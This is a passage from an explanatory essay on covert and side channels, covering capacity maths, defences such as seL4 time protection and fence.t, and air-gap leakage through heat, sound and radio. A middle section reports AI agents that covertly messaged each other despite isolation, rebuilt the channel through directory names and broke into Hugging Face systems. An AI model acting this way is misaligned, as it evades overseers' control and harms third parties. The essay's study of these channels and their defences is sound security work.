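Schroeder de Witt considers the objection that he has merely described compression, since shared knowledge acts as a codebook both sides already have, and limits on capacity already assume the sender can use any code. He agrees in one sense, but his concern is "the optimisation of what compression preserves". Compression shortens a chosen message, while a strategic sender also chooses the message that will do the most harm.

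This reply leaves the mathematics of capacity unchanged. A designer can still correctly say that WebTax can leak at most 3.6 bits an hour, but cannot conclude from this that WebTax would need months to hurt Bob. Schroeder de Witt's argument is about what designers can infer from a capacity figure, and it succeeds whenever a single short fact would cause most of the harm.

### How much the two sides must already share

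The 17-minute leak requires both programs to have the same question in mind. The less they share, the more WebTax has to spell out. At 0.001 bits per second, the approximate times are:

| What both programs already know | What WebTax sends | Bits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which question matters | The answer | 1 | 17 minutes |
| A numbered list of 1,000 questions | The question's number and the answer | 11 | 3 hours |
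| An alphabet and a language | A sentence of 20 letters | 100 | 28 hours |
| The format of the record | The whole record | 10,000 | 116 days |

Without an agreed question, the leak takes three hours, which is eleven times as long but still far less than 116 days. Even a short sentence takes little more than a day. A slow channel can therefore be dangerous even without an agreed question, as long as the two sides share a language and know where to look for the signal and how to read it.

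A misunderstanding between the two programs is harder to overcome than the need to send a longer message. Suppose there is an 80% chance that both programs settle on the same question, and that otherwise the answer is no better than a coin toss. The preparer's program then gets the right answer 90% of the time, as it would on a channel that flips one digit in ten. Repeating the message corrects random flips, but it doesn't help when the programs have settled on different questions, because the receiver misreads every copy in the same way.

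Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions without explicit agreement. He also cites preliminary work suggesting that whether independent agents find compatible schemes depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge. These findings support the separate parts of his argument, but he reports no experiment in which agents picked out the most damaging fact and leaked it through a very slow channel.

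He expects the problem to grow as agents become more capable, because the planning and coordination skills that make them useful also help them signal. He argues that more capable monitors won't necessarily compensate, since they mainly help to limit leakage, and agents can disguise their messages. This seems too pessimistic about monitoring in general, because a monitor that finds a channel early enough for someone to close it prevents the harm as well as the leak.

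### Evidence of real use

Covert channels are difficult to exploit. Millen explains that an attacker has to plant a Trojan without setting off an alarm. The Trojan must then find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long period to a program running on the same machine, also without being noticed. Robert Morris confirmed that attackers had tried to use such channels, but this is weak evidence because his complete answer was "Yes", which leaves open whether any attempt succeeded.

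Mobile phones provide better evidence. *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), a study of Android apps from Google's Play Store, found a small number of side and covert channels in active use. One leaked the IMEI, a number that identifies a handset and that an app needs permission to read. Code that the company Salmonads supplied to app developers wrote the IMEI to a hidden file on the phone's storage card when it ran in an app with permission. Other apps with the same code but no permission could then read the number from the file.

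*50 Ways to Leak Your Data* reports at least 17.6 million downloads of apps that used this channel to get the IMEI without permission. The number of actual leaks may be lower, because the file exists only if an app with permission has run on the same phone.

The Chinese technology company Baidu used the same method with an encrypted file. AppCensus' *Baidu and Salmonads Saving IMEI on the Filesystem* describes an experiment that confirmed this. The researchers put their own file on a phone's storage card, with the words "your imei" in place of the IMEI number, and installed a Disney app. The app read the file and sent those words to Baidu.

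These were simple storage channels, much faster than any limit in the Orange Book, but the message was short. An IMEI has 14 digits and a check digit, so it contains about 47 bits. It could leak in eight minutes at 0.1 bits per second, the rate below which the Orange Book did not call for auditing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more recent channel that no developer had planned. The company meant to keep AI agents isolated from one another during training and testing, but they shared access to an internal service for downloading software packages. In May an agent left a note on the service asking others for a missing file, and agents began using the service as a message board. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages. By 8 July agents had restored contact by encoding messages in directory names.

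*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) described the July measures as an attempt to stop the messages. According to OpenAI's later account, clearing the board was a side effect, and the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed. The episode therefore shows how easily the agents replaced a lost channel, but not how they would have coped with a deliberate effort to close every channel.

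OpenAI found that one agent would typically leave a note as a memory aid. Others would notice it and realise they could use the same place to communicate, so the agents didn't need a secret code. OpenAI believes the habit spread from other training tasks in which agents were allowed to work together. This fits the suggestion that coordination depends on shared material and experience.

At least one of the messages was very short. The agents were breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test problems. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code there, another wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. A choice between going ahead and waiting is only one bit, though the word presumably made sense because of the longer messages before it. Schroeder de Witt is partly worried about small signals like this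 directing harmful actions. But the agents were not working within a tight capacity limit, and they mostly exchanged attack methods and credentials, not a single damaging fact about a customer.

None of the documented cases from phones or OpenAI relied on a timing channel. This is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because investigators can find files and directory names afterward, while a delay may leave no trace.

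## Reducing covert channels, and the dispute over eliminating them

Moskowitz and Kang point out that a designer can lower a channel's capacity by making its symbols noisier or slower. The designer can close the channel altogether only by stopping High's behaviour from affecting what Low observes, as Lampson's enforcement rule requires. Both approaches have a drawback, usually reduced speed.

### Dividing the machine in advance

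The simplest way to close a channel is to give each level a fixed share of the resource, which Proctor and Neumann call static allocation. If WebTax and Preparer's program take turns in fixed time slots, and the processor stays idle when WebTax doesn't need its slot, Preparer's program always waits the same amount of time. The drawback is the idle time. If WebTax gets half the slots but needs only a fifth of its share, 40% of the processor's time is wasted.

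Dynamic allocation gives machine time to whichever program can use it, which is efficient but leaks information. It would not leak on a machine so fast that no program ever had to wait, but Proctor and Neumann note that fixed shares would also be sufficient there, so dynamic allocation would have no advantage.

They suggest two compromises. Under delayed allocation, High can borrow processor time that Low leaves unused, if Low can always reclaim it without detecting that High had it. If reclaiming the processor from High takes a millisecond, Low must also wait a millisecond when the processor is free. Low can never borrow from High, because the amount available would reveal how busy High was.

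Under manual allocation, people's actions change each level's share of processor time. For example, the system could set the shares according to how many users have logged in at each level. A Trojan cannot influence the shares if logins reach the system by a path that no program can imitate. If the number of High users is secret, Low's share must not depend on it. Manual allocation wastes less processor time than fixed shares, but it responds to expected rather than actual load.

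### Adding noise

In *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time* (1991), Wei-Ming Hu described a way to make the receiver's measurements less precise instead. Fuzzy time makes every clock available to a program slightly random. Hu's team built it into a secure operating system for VAX computers. Unlike Lipner's virtual time, it still lets programs keep approximate track of real time.

If random errors of a few milliseconds hide a one-millisecond delay, the sender can switch to 100-millisecond delays. The receiver can then read the signal again, but each digit takes about a hundred times as long, so fuzzy time slows the channel without closing it. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* makes the same objection to processor designs that randomise where data goes in a cache.

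Noise can also burden honest users. Moskowitz and Kang calculated this burden for a database that keeps copies of Low's data at higher levels. When Low changes an item, all the users vote, and a single vote against cancels the change. High can send a 1 by voting against and a 0 by voting in favour. If anyone else votes against, a 0 becomes a 1, so this is a Z-channel.

The system could make the channel noisier by adding random votes against. But these also cancel honest changes, which Low then has to submit again. With 13 users besides High and Low, their model gives:

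| Chance that each user votes against | Capacity, bits per attempt | Average attempts before an honest change succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 28 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

The noise hinders honest users about as much as it hinders the Trojan. At 20%, the channel's capacity is about 1/34 of what it is without noise, and an honest user needs 28 times as many attempts to make a change.

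### Releasing output on a schedule

A system can hide a program's timing by holding its output and releasing it at set times. If the machine releases one of WebTax's results every second, an observer learns nothing from the timing. Choosing the interval is difficult because a slow job may have nothing ready when its slot arrives.

Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed a way to adjust the interval in *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels* (2010). In a simple version, a trusted program releases one result per interval. If no result is ready, it leaves the slot empty and doubles the interval from then on. An observer who knows this rule can predict the timing of the releases except for which slots will be empty, so only the empty slots carry information.

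Askarov, Zhang and Myers proved that the total leak grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the elapsed time. One can see why by counting. Suppose the first interval lasts one millisecond. Since the interval doubles each time, k empty slots take at least 2ᵏ − 1 milliseconds, as in Moskowitz and Kang's example of a channel that slows down with every use. After T milliseconds there can have been at most log₂(T + 1) empty slots. Saying when each one occurred takes at most log₂(T + 1) bits, so

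total leak ≤ (log₂(T + 1))² bits

This is less than 400 bits after a million milliseconds (17 minutes) and less than 900 after a billion (about 12 days). A million-bit file of tax records would effectively never arrive.

WebTax can still send short messages. By choosing which of the first 1,024 slots to leave empty, it can send ten bits, enough for Bob's income, in about a second. The scheme also slows an honest program's later results if the program misses a slot.

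### The payroll problem

These defences are easiest to apply when Low does not need to know what High is doing. Moskowitz and Kang give an example in which it does. Once a week, a Low program asks a High program to calculate an employee's pay. The High program reads the hours worked, which are Low data, and replies when it has finished. The Low program must wait for this reply before resetting the hours to zero, because if it reset them too early the employee would get no pay. But the High program can signal to the Low program by replying quickly or slowly.

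Ravi Sandhu, Roshan Thomas and Sushil Jajodia had proposed a version without this channel. A filter between the levels immediately sends the Low program an empty reply and blocks anything High sends back. The Low program resets the hours without waiting, and the database keeps the old figure as a separate version for the High program to read later.

Moskowitz and Kang agree that this closes the channel but consider the method unreliable. The database has limited space, so it must eventually delete old versions. It cannot first check whether the High program has read them, since that would reveal High's activity to Low. The request might also get lost, or the High program might not be ready for it. The Low program would receive the same empty reply and reset the hours anyway, so the employee could go unpaid without anyone at Low's level finding out. A genuine reply would have let the Low program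 resend the request or leave the hours alone.

Proctor and Neumann had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. They wrote that a system could deliver messages from Low to High reliably and without a covert channel if it reserved enough space at High for every possible message. But they thought this would waste too much space to be practical.

### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a compromise that keeps the replies but makes them much less informative. The Pump is a trusted program between Low and High with a buffer that holds n messages. It stores each message from Low, sends Low an acknowledgement, and passes the message on when High is ready. The acknowledgement therefore confirms only that the Pump has stored the message, whether or not High has read it. If the buffer is in permanent storage, the message also survives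 a crash.

A buffer alone does not close the channel. High can stop reading until the buffer is full. The Pump can then accept a new message only when High removes an old one, so High controls the timing of every acknowledgement. If High delays each one by one or two ticks, this is the noiseless channel whose capacity is log₂ φ, or 0.694 bits per tick. With an unlimited choice of delays, the capacity rises to 1 bit per tick.

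The Pump therefore adds a random delay to each acknowledgement. It keeps a moving average of the time High took to accept the last m messages, and sets the random delays so that Low's average wait is about the same. Faster acknowledgements would tend to fill the buffer, and slower ones would leave High waiting for messages. When neither side is cheating, the delay barely slows Low, because Low could not send messages faster than High reads them for long.

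The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 10 milliseconds, High could delay an acknowledgement by 11 milliseconds, and Low would know that the delay was not random.

Some information still gets through, because Low's average wait follows High's. But a single slow response changes an average over m messages by only 1/m of the added delay, and the random delays obscure the change, so High has to stay slow for a long time to send a clear signal. Kang and Moskowitz conclude that the capacity is less than 1/n of what it would be with ordinary acknowledgements, as long as m is at least n. If ordinary acknowledgements could leak 1,000 bits per second, a buffer for 100 messages would reduce the limit to 10 bits per second, and a buffer for 1,000 messages would reduce it to the Orange Book's 1 bit per second.

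This limit is partly an informed estimate. Kang and Moskowitz considered three attacks on the Pump. For the one in which High only manipulates the moving average, they say a full analysis would be complicated and that they "feel" the limit still holds.

### Time protection in seL4

Programs that do not need to exchange messages can do without the Pump, and for these programs, researchers working on seL4 have tried to close timing channels completely. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) divided the programs into isolated groups called domains and looked for all the hardware the domains share. Their method either gives each domain its own part of that hardware or resets the hardware before another domain uses it.

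They divide the larger caches by page colouring. A memory page's physical address determines which cache sets can hold its data, so the system can sort pages into groups, called colours, such that pages of different colours never use the same sets. A 1,024-kilobyte cache with 16 slots per set and 4-kilobyte pages has 1,024/(16 × 4) = 16 colours. WebTax could have eight and Preparer's program the other eight.

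The small caches inside a processor core cannot be divided like this, so the kernel empties them when it switches domains. At the end of WebTax's time slice, it does the following:

1. It blocks interrupts from WebTax's devices, so that they cannot disturb the next domain.
2. It switches to a separate copy of the kernel that serves only Preparer's domain.
3. It flushes the core's caches, its record of recent address translations and its branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next.
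4. It reads the small amount of data that all the kernel copies share, to leave that data in the same state every time.
5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the slice ended, and then starts Preparer's program.

The separate kernels are necessary because a program leaves traces in the cache when it calls the kernel. Ge and colleagues demonstrated this on an Intel processor with two programs that had separate cache colours but shared a kernel. One program leaked 395 bits per second to the other just by choosing which system call to make. With separate kernels, the leak per time slice fell by a factor of more than a thousand.

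The wait in step 5 is needed because flushing takes longer when the cache contains many changes that the processor must write back to memory. On an Arm processor, the sender could convey 1.4 bits at a time by varying the number of changes. Waiting for the worst-case time closed this channel.

Time protection closed all the channels that Ge and colleagues tested on the Arm processor. On the Intel processor, a channel of about 0.05 bits per use remained in a mid-sized cache. They attributed it to the prefetcher, which loads data that a program seems likely to need. The kernel could not reset the prefetcher, but when they turned it off, the leak fell to about 0.006 bits.

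Full time protection slowed the benchmarks by at most 5.5%. Some programs ran faster, because the neighbouring program could no longer push their data out of the cache.

### The fence.t instruction

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) describes a processor that can reset itself properly. Its authors added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source core based on RISC-V, a processor standard that anyone may use and extend. They compared several versions by measuring how much a Trojan could send through the data cache in each round:

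| What happens at each switch | Leak, thousandths of a bit | Most that noise alone would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| The kernel tries to clear the cache with existing instructions | 1,165 | 0.5 |
| The core clears its caches and predictors | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| The core also clears smaller parts that the researchers had identified | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| The core resets everything except the state that programs are meant to see | 21.9 | 27.8 |

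With no protection, the Trojan could have leaked a 256-bit encryption key in under a third of a second. Clearing the caches and predictors was not enough, because other parts of the core also retained traces of earlier activity. For example, the cache used a number generator to choose which data to replace, and the generator's state carried over from one program to the next. When the researchers cleared these parts too, most channels closed, but a signal sometimes reappeared in the data cache. The parts did not all reset at once, so information could move from a part not yet cleared to one that already had been.

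The final version resets everything by default. Designers have to list only what must survive, such as the contents of the program's registers, and if they forget something, the program fails instead of leaking. This partly avoids Lampson's problem of finding every channel. The measured leak in the last row is larger than in the third row, but it is small enough to be noise, so it is not evidence of a channel.

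Resetting without a fixed waiting time made the leak worse, because the time needed to write changed data back to memory revealed almost 8 bits per switch. With the wait included, fence.t took up about 2.1% of the processor's time at a thousand switches per second, and it needed 0.4% more silicon.

In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) extended the method to a faster commercial core that executes instructions out of order. This core keeps a table showing where each register's contents are. The table affects timing, so it has to be cleared, but clearing it would lose the program's data. They therefore save the registers to memory first and restore them afterwards. The extended method closed the three channels they tested, and benchmark programs ran 1.0% slower on average with a switch every 10 million processor cycles.

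### A conditional proof

Tests can miss an attack that nobody has tried, so Buckley and colleagues looked for a proof. Such proofs usually compare two runs with different secrets. That is difficult here because processors can reorder memory accesses in ways that manufacturers do not document, so nobody knows the exact sequence in either run.

Their model instead records every address the kernel might touch during a step, and allows any sequence of accesses to those addresses. If the addresses all lie in the current domain's part of memory, no sequence can affect another domain's cache space. The model then flushes the core to remove any remaining traces, and waits until the worst-case time has passed to hide how long the flush took.

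The theorem, which a computer has checked, has the form "if A, then B". A says that the kernel leaks nothing in a model without caches or time, touches only the addresses it should, and switches domains correctly. B says that it still leaks nothing when the model includes caches and time. The theorem also has limits:

- The computer has one core, with no hardware multithreading, so two programs never run at the same moment.
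- The domains do not communicate at all.
- The hardware does what the model expects. For example, it flushes the core completely and keeps different colours apart.
- Physical channels such as heat, sound and power use are excluded.

While working on the proof, Buckley and colleagues found a mistake in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had assumed that reading the kernels' shared data at every switch would always leave that data in the same state in the cache, but no set of ordinary reads can guarantee this unless the designers know exactly how the cache chooses what to replace. Buckley and colleagues found that the kernels could share much less data and always access it in the same order, which should avoid the problem.

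In 2023, researchers had not yet shown that A holds for seL4. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) explains one of the missing steps. An existing proof shows that seL4's C code behaves like an intermediate version written in Haskell. Researchers have to extend that proof to show that the C code also stays within the right addresses.

Rob Sison, a lead author of the 2023 paper, described the project's progress in a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?* According to its abstract, a new approach had removed the main reason the work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs, but the proof for the C code was still unfinished.

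The hardware assumptions also need support. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design leaks no more through timing than such a contract allows. The kernel also needs a value for how long to wait at each switch. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* reports that a tool can now analyse the timing of the whole kernel, but the results are not yet meaningful because the tool uses placeholder values for hardware speed.

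Allowing domains to communicate brings back a form of the payroll problem. Suppose Preparer's program may send notifications to WebTax, but no information may return. Buckley and colleagues point out that the time needed to send a notification depends on what WebTax has left in its part of the cache, so Preparer's program can learn something about WebTax without a reply. Making every notification take the same time would not be enough, because the kernel's work on WebTax's side also leaves traces in the core's own caches. Sison's team has evaluated designs for truly one-way communication but has not yet verified them.

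### Whether covert channels are inevitable

Moskowitz and Kang argue that many practical high-assurance systems can never be completely free of covert channels. In their view, a practical system must be reliable and fast as well as secure. It must confirm that messages have arrived and complete a group of related changes either fully or not at all. Information must also flow from Low to High, since they would otherwise regard the two levels as separate systems.

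Proctor and Neumann reject the belief that covert channels are inevitable in practical systems, and think it has made security standards too tolerant of them. But they expect less from a practical system, because they think most people who work with several levels of data only need to do ordinary work at one level while reading data from the levels below.

Their design gives every level its own processors, so that High and Low programs never compete for one. High can read Low data through a special disk drive that serves each level on a schedule. At the end of each period, the drive returns its arm to a set position, which prevents the disk-arm channel. They believed such a drive was feasible, but nobody had tried to build one.

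Separate processors would be too expensive for an organisation with hundreds of levels. Proctor and Neumann therefore let levels share a processor if every user who may see one of them may see them all. A leak between those levels would not give anyone access to new secrets. This works well when there are only a few kinds of clearance, but n unrelated clearances can require 2ⁿ − 1 groups, or 31 for five clearances.

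The two sides agree about the payroll system but disagree about whether manual work is an acceptable solution. Proctor and Neumann concede that their design cannot fully automate reliable messages from Low to High, so people would do part of the work. They accept this inconvenience because the only practical alternatives they see would leak, and because they think many applications, perhaps most, do not need such messages. Moskowitz and Kang consider reliable messages a basic requirement, so they do not think a system that depends on manual work solves the problem.

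Faster hardware would not resolve the conflict between reliable messages and secrecy. If High can stop reading for as long as it likes, any buffer will eventually fill. The system must then either make Low wait, which reveals something about High, or lose messages. Reserving space in advance works only if Low sends a limited number of messages before High catches up. Moskowitz and Kang are therefore right about systems that guarantee delivery without such a limit, but it does not follow that every useful system must leak.

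Research on seL4 has weakened Proctor and Neumann's claim that a general-purpose processor shared between levels "seems doomed to have some covert channels". The 2013 proof ruled out storage channels in the state it modelled, and in tests on one core, fence.t closed every timing channel measured, with an overhead of about 2%. That figure includes only the overhead of switching, and leaves out the processor time that a domain wastes when it does not use all of its fixed slice.

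Neither result covers several cores running different domains at once, because the cores compete for access to memory and this creates a channel between them. Ge and colleagues thought closing this channel was probably impossible on the hardware of 2018. When confinement was required, they avoided the channel by running only one domain at a time. Proctor and Neumann's separate processors would not share memory, although even unconnected machines can affect each other through heat, sound and radio waves.

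## Physical channels through walls, shields and air gaps

If Bob gives WebTax its own computer with no network connection, and Preparer's program runs on a separate machine in the same office, the two programs no longer share a processor, a cache or a disk. But the machines still share the surrounding air and an electricity supply. Researchers have measured how much data can cross such an air gap.

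### Measured channels

A busy processor warms the air around it, and most computers contain heat sensors to prevent overheating. Guri (2015), in *BitWhisper*, used this heat and these sensors to connect two infected desktop computers. The sender computed hard to warm its neighbour and went idle to let it cool. When the machines stood side by side, the receiver took three minutes to warm by 1°C, and each centimetre between them added about 20 seconds. The channel works in both directions, since either machine can heat the other.

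Sound is much faster. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used a computer's speakers to play tones of 18.5 and 19.5 kilohertz, which most adults can't hear, and an infected smartwatch to record them. At 5 bits per second, the watch received a laptop's signal without errors at every distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits per second, the results were erratic, with no errors at 7 or 9 metres but complete failure at 8. Apart from the complete failure, the error rates are all roughly multiples of 1 in 24, so each test may have involved only a few dozen bits. The experiment shows that the channel works but doesn't establish its range precisely.

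A computer without speakers can still leak data through sound. *BeatCoin*, a 2018 paper on stealing the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, estimates that malware could leak a 256-bit key in about half an hour or less by changing the noise of a fan, or in two or three minutes with the noise of a hard disk's arm. It gives similar or shorter times for a disk's indicator light, if a camera can see it. Light can also carry a signal much further than sound, unless a wall or a blind blocks it. *PowerHammer* (2018) mentions malware that uses the infrared lamps of security cameras to signal over hundreds of metres.

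Radio waves can pass through walls. Changing currents make the wires inside a computer act as weak aerials, and Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, controlled these emissions by writing rapidly to memory or pausing. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPEST-LoRa*, instead designed images that made a video cable emit signals in the format of LoRa, a long-range radio system for sensors and other small devices. Ordinary LoRa equipment could receive the data, even through a few concrete walls. The malware can switch off the screen while the cable keeps transmitting, so a passer-by sees nothing unusual.

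*ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) describes sending data through the magnetic field around a computer's supply wires, which grows stronger when the processor works harder. At 1 metre, a desktop PC sent 1 bit per second with 10% of the bits wrong. MacKay's example channel has the same error rate, so the capacity was about 0.53 bits per second. The malware needs no special privileges and works from inside a virtual machine, because it only has to keep the processor busy. The receiver was a dedicated sensor, but according to *Mind The Gap* (2024), a nearby smartphone can also pick up magnetic signals.

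Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026), in *SPECTER*, used malware to signal by switching a computer's USB devices on and off. An app on a phone plugged into the computer could read the message by detecting whether the phone was charging. With an iPhone, the researchers watched the charging symbol instead. A mouse also worked, because its light went out when the computer disabled it. The results depended heavily on the equipment. Three of five accessories gave a usable channel on a Windows laptop, but none did on a desktop running Ubuntu. The malware also needs administrator rights.

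The table gives the highest rate and the greatest distance for each carrier, which usually come from different tests.

| Carrier | Highest rate | Greatest distance | 256-bit key at the highest rate | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | Infected computer |
| USB power | 1 bit per second | In view of the device | 4 minutes | Observer or camera |
| Magnetic field | 40 bits per second | About 1 m | 6 seconds | Hidden sensor |
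| Sound | 50 bits per second | 9 m | 5 seconds | Infected smartwatch |
| Radio from memory | 1,000 bits per second | 7 m | 0.3 seconds | Radio receiver |
| Radio from a video cable | 21,600 bits per second | 87.5 m | 0.01 seconds | LoRa receiver |

Four of the six rows come from Guri's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University, but the fastest channel and the USB channel come from other groups.

### Whether the attacker has to get in first

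Every channel in the table needs a cooperating program on the sending machine, so an outside attacker has to infect the isolated computer first. Stuxnet did this by spreading on infected USB drives, and Guri counts it among more than 25 pieces of malware that targeted air-gapped or highly secured networks. A USB drive can also carry data out far faster than heat or sound can, so physical channels are most useful to an attacker who can get a drive into the building but not back out.

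The hardest step in these attacks is breaking into the machine. In Lampson's problem, the owner of a borrowed program can skip that step because the user installs the program himself, as Bob did with WebTax.

Side channels need no cooperating program. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes researchers recovering a 4,096-bit encryption key within an hour from the sounds a laptop made while using the key. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, cite an attack that recovered keys from several metres away with consumer-grade radio equipment. The chips in that attack contained radio transmitters, which broadcast traces of the chips' power use, so the result doesn't directly apply to a computer without a radio.

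An attacker may not have to be nearby. *Lend Me Your Ear*, a paper whose abstract Schneier (2024) reprints in *Side Channels Are Common*, reports that a PC's built-in microphone picks up electromagnetic traces of the machine's computations. An ordinary voice call then transmits them. In one test, the researchers stole a secret signing key from the other party to a call. Distance and shielding don't help here, because the signal leaves through a connection the user has chosen to open.

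Air gaps are also supposed to keep signals out. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, turned devices with no radio into receivers by running their own code on them. The metal tracks on a circuit board act as an aerial, and a component that normally measures voltages records the signal. An ordinary development board received 1,000 bits per second over 20 metres without a line of sight. All 14 devices they tested responded to radio signals, including several cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker could use such a channel to send new instructions to malware already in place.

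### Shielding and skin depth

The usual protection against radio leaks is a closed metal box or room, known as a Faraday cage. A changing field drives currents in the metal, and these currents weaken the field as it travels inwards. The skin depth δ is the depth at which the field has fallen to 1/e of its strength, or about 37%:

δ = √(2/(ωμσ))

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the metal's magnetic permeability and σ is its electrical conductivity. After a thickness d, the remaining fraction is e^(−d/δ). Since ω is in the denominator, slow fields penetrate further than fast ones. For copper, absorption alone gives:

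| Frequency | Skin depth | Field left after 1 mm | Thickness that leaves one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 0.066 mm | 0.00003% | 0.9 mm |
| 1 kHz | 2.1 mm | 62% | 2.9 cm |
| 50 Hz | 9.3 mm | 90% | 13 cm |
| 4.7 Hz | 30 mm | 97% | 42 cm |

A millimetre of copper blocks a 1-megahertz radio signal very well but barely weakens a 50-hertz magnetic field. The skin depth is infinite at zero frequency, so a compass still works inside a copper cage.

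A real enclosure shields somewhat better than these figures, because it also reflects part of the field and because currents flow around the whole box. Guri and colleagues calculated that a closed metal cube with walls up to 3 millimetres thick weakens fields below 50 hertz by at most 5 decibels, which leaves at least 56% of their strength. They then put a PC in a Faraday cage and detected its 4.7-hertz signal from 1 metre away, at nearly twice the strength of the background. They don't say that they used shielding when they tested data rates, so this shows that the signal gets out of the cage but not how fast it could carry data.

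Mu-metal, an alloy, shields better than copper at low frequencies because its very high permeability gives it a much smaller skin depth. But a magnetically shielded room needs several layers of such material, weighs several tons and is expensive. Keeping unknown sensors away from a machine might be a cheaper way to protect it, since magnetic fields fade quickly with distance.

### The capacity of a very weak signal

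However thick the metal is, the fraction e^(−d/δ) never reaches zero. To find out whether a faint remnant matters, one can use Shannon's formula for a continuous signal in Gaussian noise, spread evenly over the available frequencies:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

W is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal can use, in hertz. P is the signal's average power at the receiver, and N is the noise power. Moskowitz and Kang quote this formula to object to the common habit of calling a covert channel's capacity its "bandwidth". A channel can have a wide bandwidth and hardly any capacity.

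Suppose a signal from Bob's shielded computer has a bandwidth of 1 kilohertz and a millionth of the power of the noise. Then

C = 1,000 × log₂(1.000001) ≈ 0.0014 bits per second

The signal would be invisible on an oscilloscope, but an ideal code could transmit a 256-bit key in about 180,000 seconds, or two days. The receiver can find the signal by looking for known patterns, because the noise averages out over a long time while the patterns do not.

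For very weak signals, the capacity is approximately 1.44 × W × P/N, so it reaches zero only if the signal power P does. Extra shielding that cuts P by a factor of a thousand makes a message take a thousand times as long, so one that took two days would take more than five years.

Distance has the same effect. The strength of the magnetic field in the ODINI experiment falls with the cube of the distance, so its power falls with the sixth power, and moving the sensor ten times further away cuts the power by a million. In the cage experiment, the signal had about three times the power of the noise at 1 metre. If the noise stays the same and the bandwidth is 50 hertz, the formula gives:

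| Distance | P/N | Capacity, bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 | 100 | 2.6 seconds |
| 10 m | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 | 14 days |
| 100 m | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 37,000 years |

These are rough upper limits for that sensor. The actual transmissions were far slower, at 1 bit per second from 1 metre, because they used a very simple code. A more sensitive sensor could exceed the limits in the table. Bob could still reasonably ignore a magnetic leak at 100 metres, although its calculated capacity is greater than zero.

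### The physical case for universal coupling

Heat, sound and magnetism are only the carriers that researchers have tested. Physics gives good support for the more general claim that every physical system is coupled to its surroundings, but this alone does not show that no boundary can be sealed.

Gravity is the most obvious example, since everything with mass or energy produces it and no known material blocks it. If Bob puts a one-kilogram weight on his desk, it accelerates objects 10 metres away by about 7 × 10⁻¹³ metres per second squared, less than a ten-trillionth of the acceleration from Earth's gravity. But gravity doesn't reveal every change. The pull outside a spherical object depends only on the object's total mass and the distance to its centre, so a ball that swelled and shrank while remaining perfectly spherical would exert the same pull on everything outside it.

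Thermal radiation is harder to avoid in a computer. Every object above absolute zero gives off electromagnetic radiation, and gives off more as it warms. If a computation warms one square metre of a dark surface at room temperature by a thousandth of a degree, the surface radiates about 6 milliwatts more. Insulation slows the heat and smooths out rapid changes, much as metal does to a magnetic field, but the heat eventually escapes.

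The third example comes from quantum physics. A sufficiently isolated particle can behave as though it were in two places at once. When air molecules or photons bounce off it, they carry away a trace of its position and this behaviour disappears, a process called decoherence. Engineers who build quantum computers use extreme cold, vacuum and shielding to prevent it, but the quantum states still don't last indefinitely. This is strong evidence that isolation is imperfect in practice. But random disturbances from outside can also cause decoherence, so it doesn't always mean that usable information has escaped. Information that does escape may be spread over so many particles that nobody could collect it.

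These physical effects leak a secret only if they depend on it. If WebTax made its computer draw exactly 100 watts whatever Bob earned, an observer could tell from the heat that the machine was on but learn nothing about his income. This is Lampson's masking applied to a physical channel. A real power supply can hold the power draw steady only to within some small error, and if that error depends on Bob's income, his income still affects the heat.

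It helps to separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- High's behaviour has some influence outside the boundary.
- The influence gives Low a channel with a capacity above zero.
- Low can receive a harmful message in the time available.

Physics makes it very plausible that any ordinary machine has some influence on its surroundings, but experiments often don't show that anyone can use that influence. The 2021 review of attacks on mobile devices describes researchers who measured the temperature of a small chip for 20 seconds while it handled a single byte. The temperature rose noticeably with the number of 1s in the byte, so it carried information about the data, but the researchers did not show that they could recover a complete key. In one of Choi and colleagues' tests, the computer disabled a wireless headset's USB adapter, but the music kept playing. A listener could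 not tell a 1 from a 0, even though the command had changed the computer's state.

### Thresholds and the speed of light

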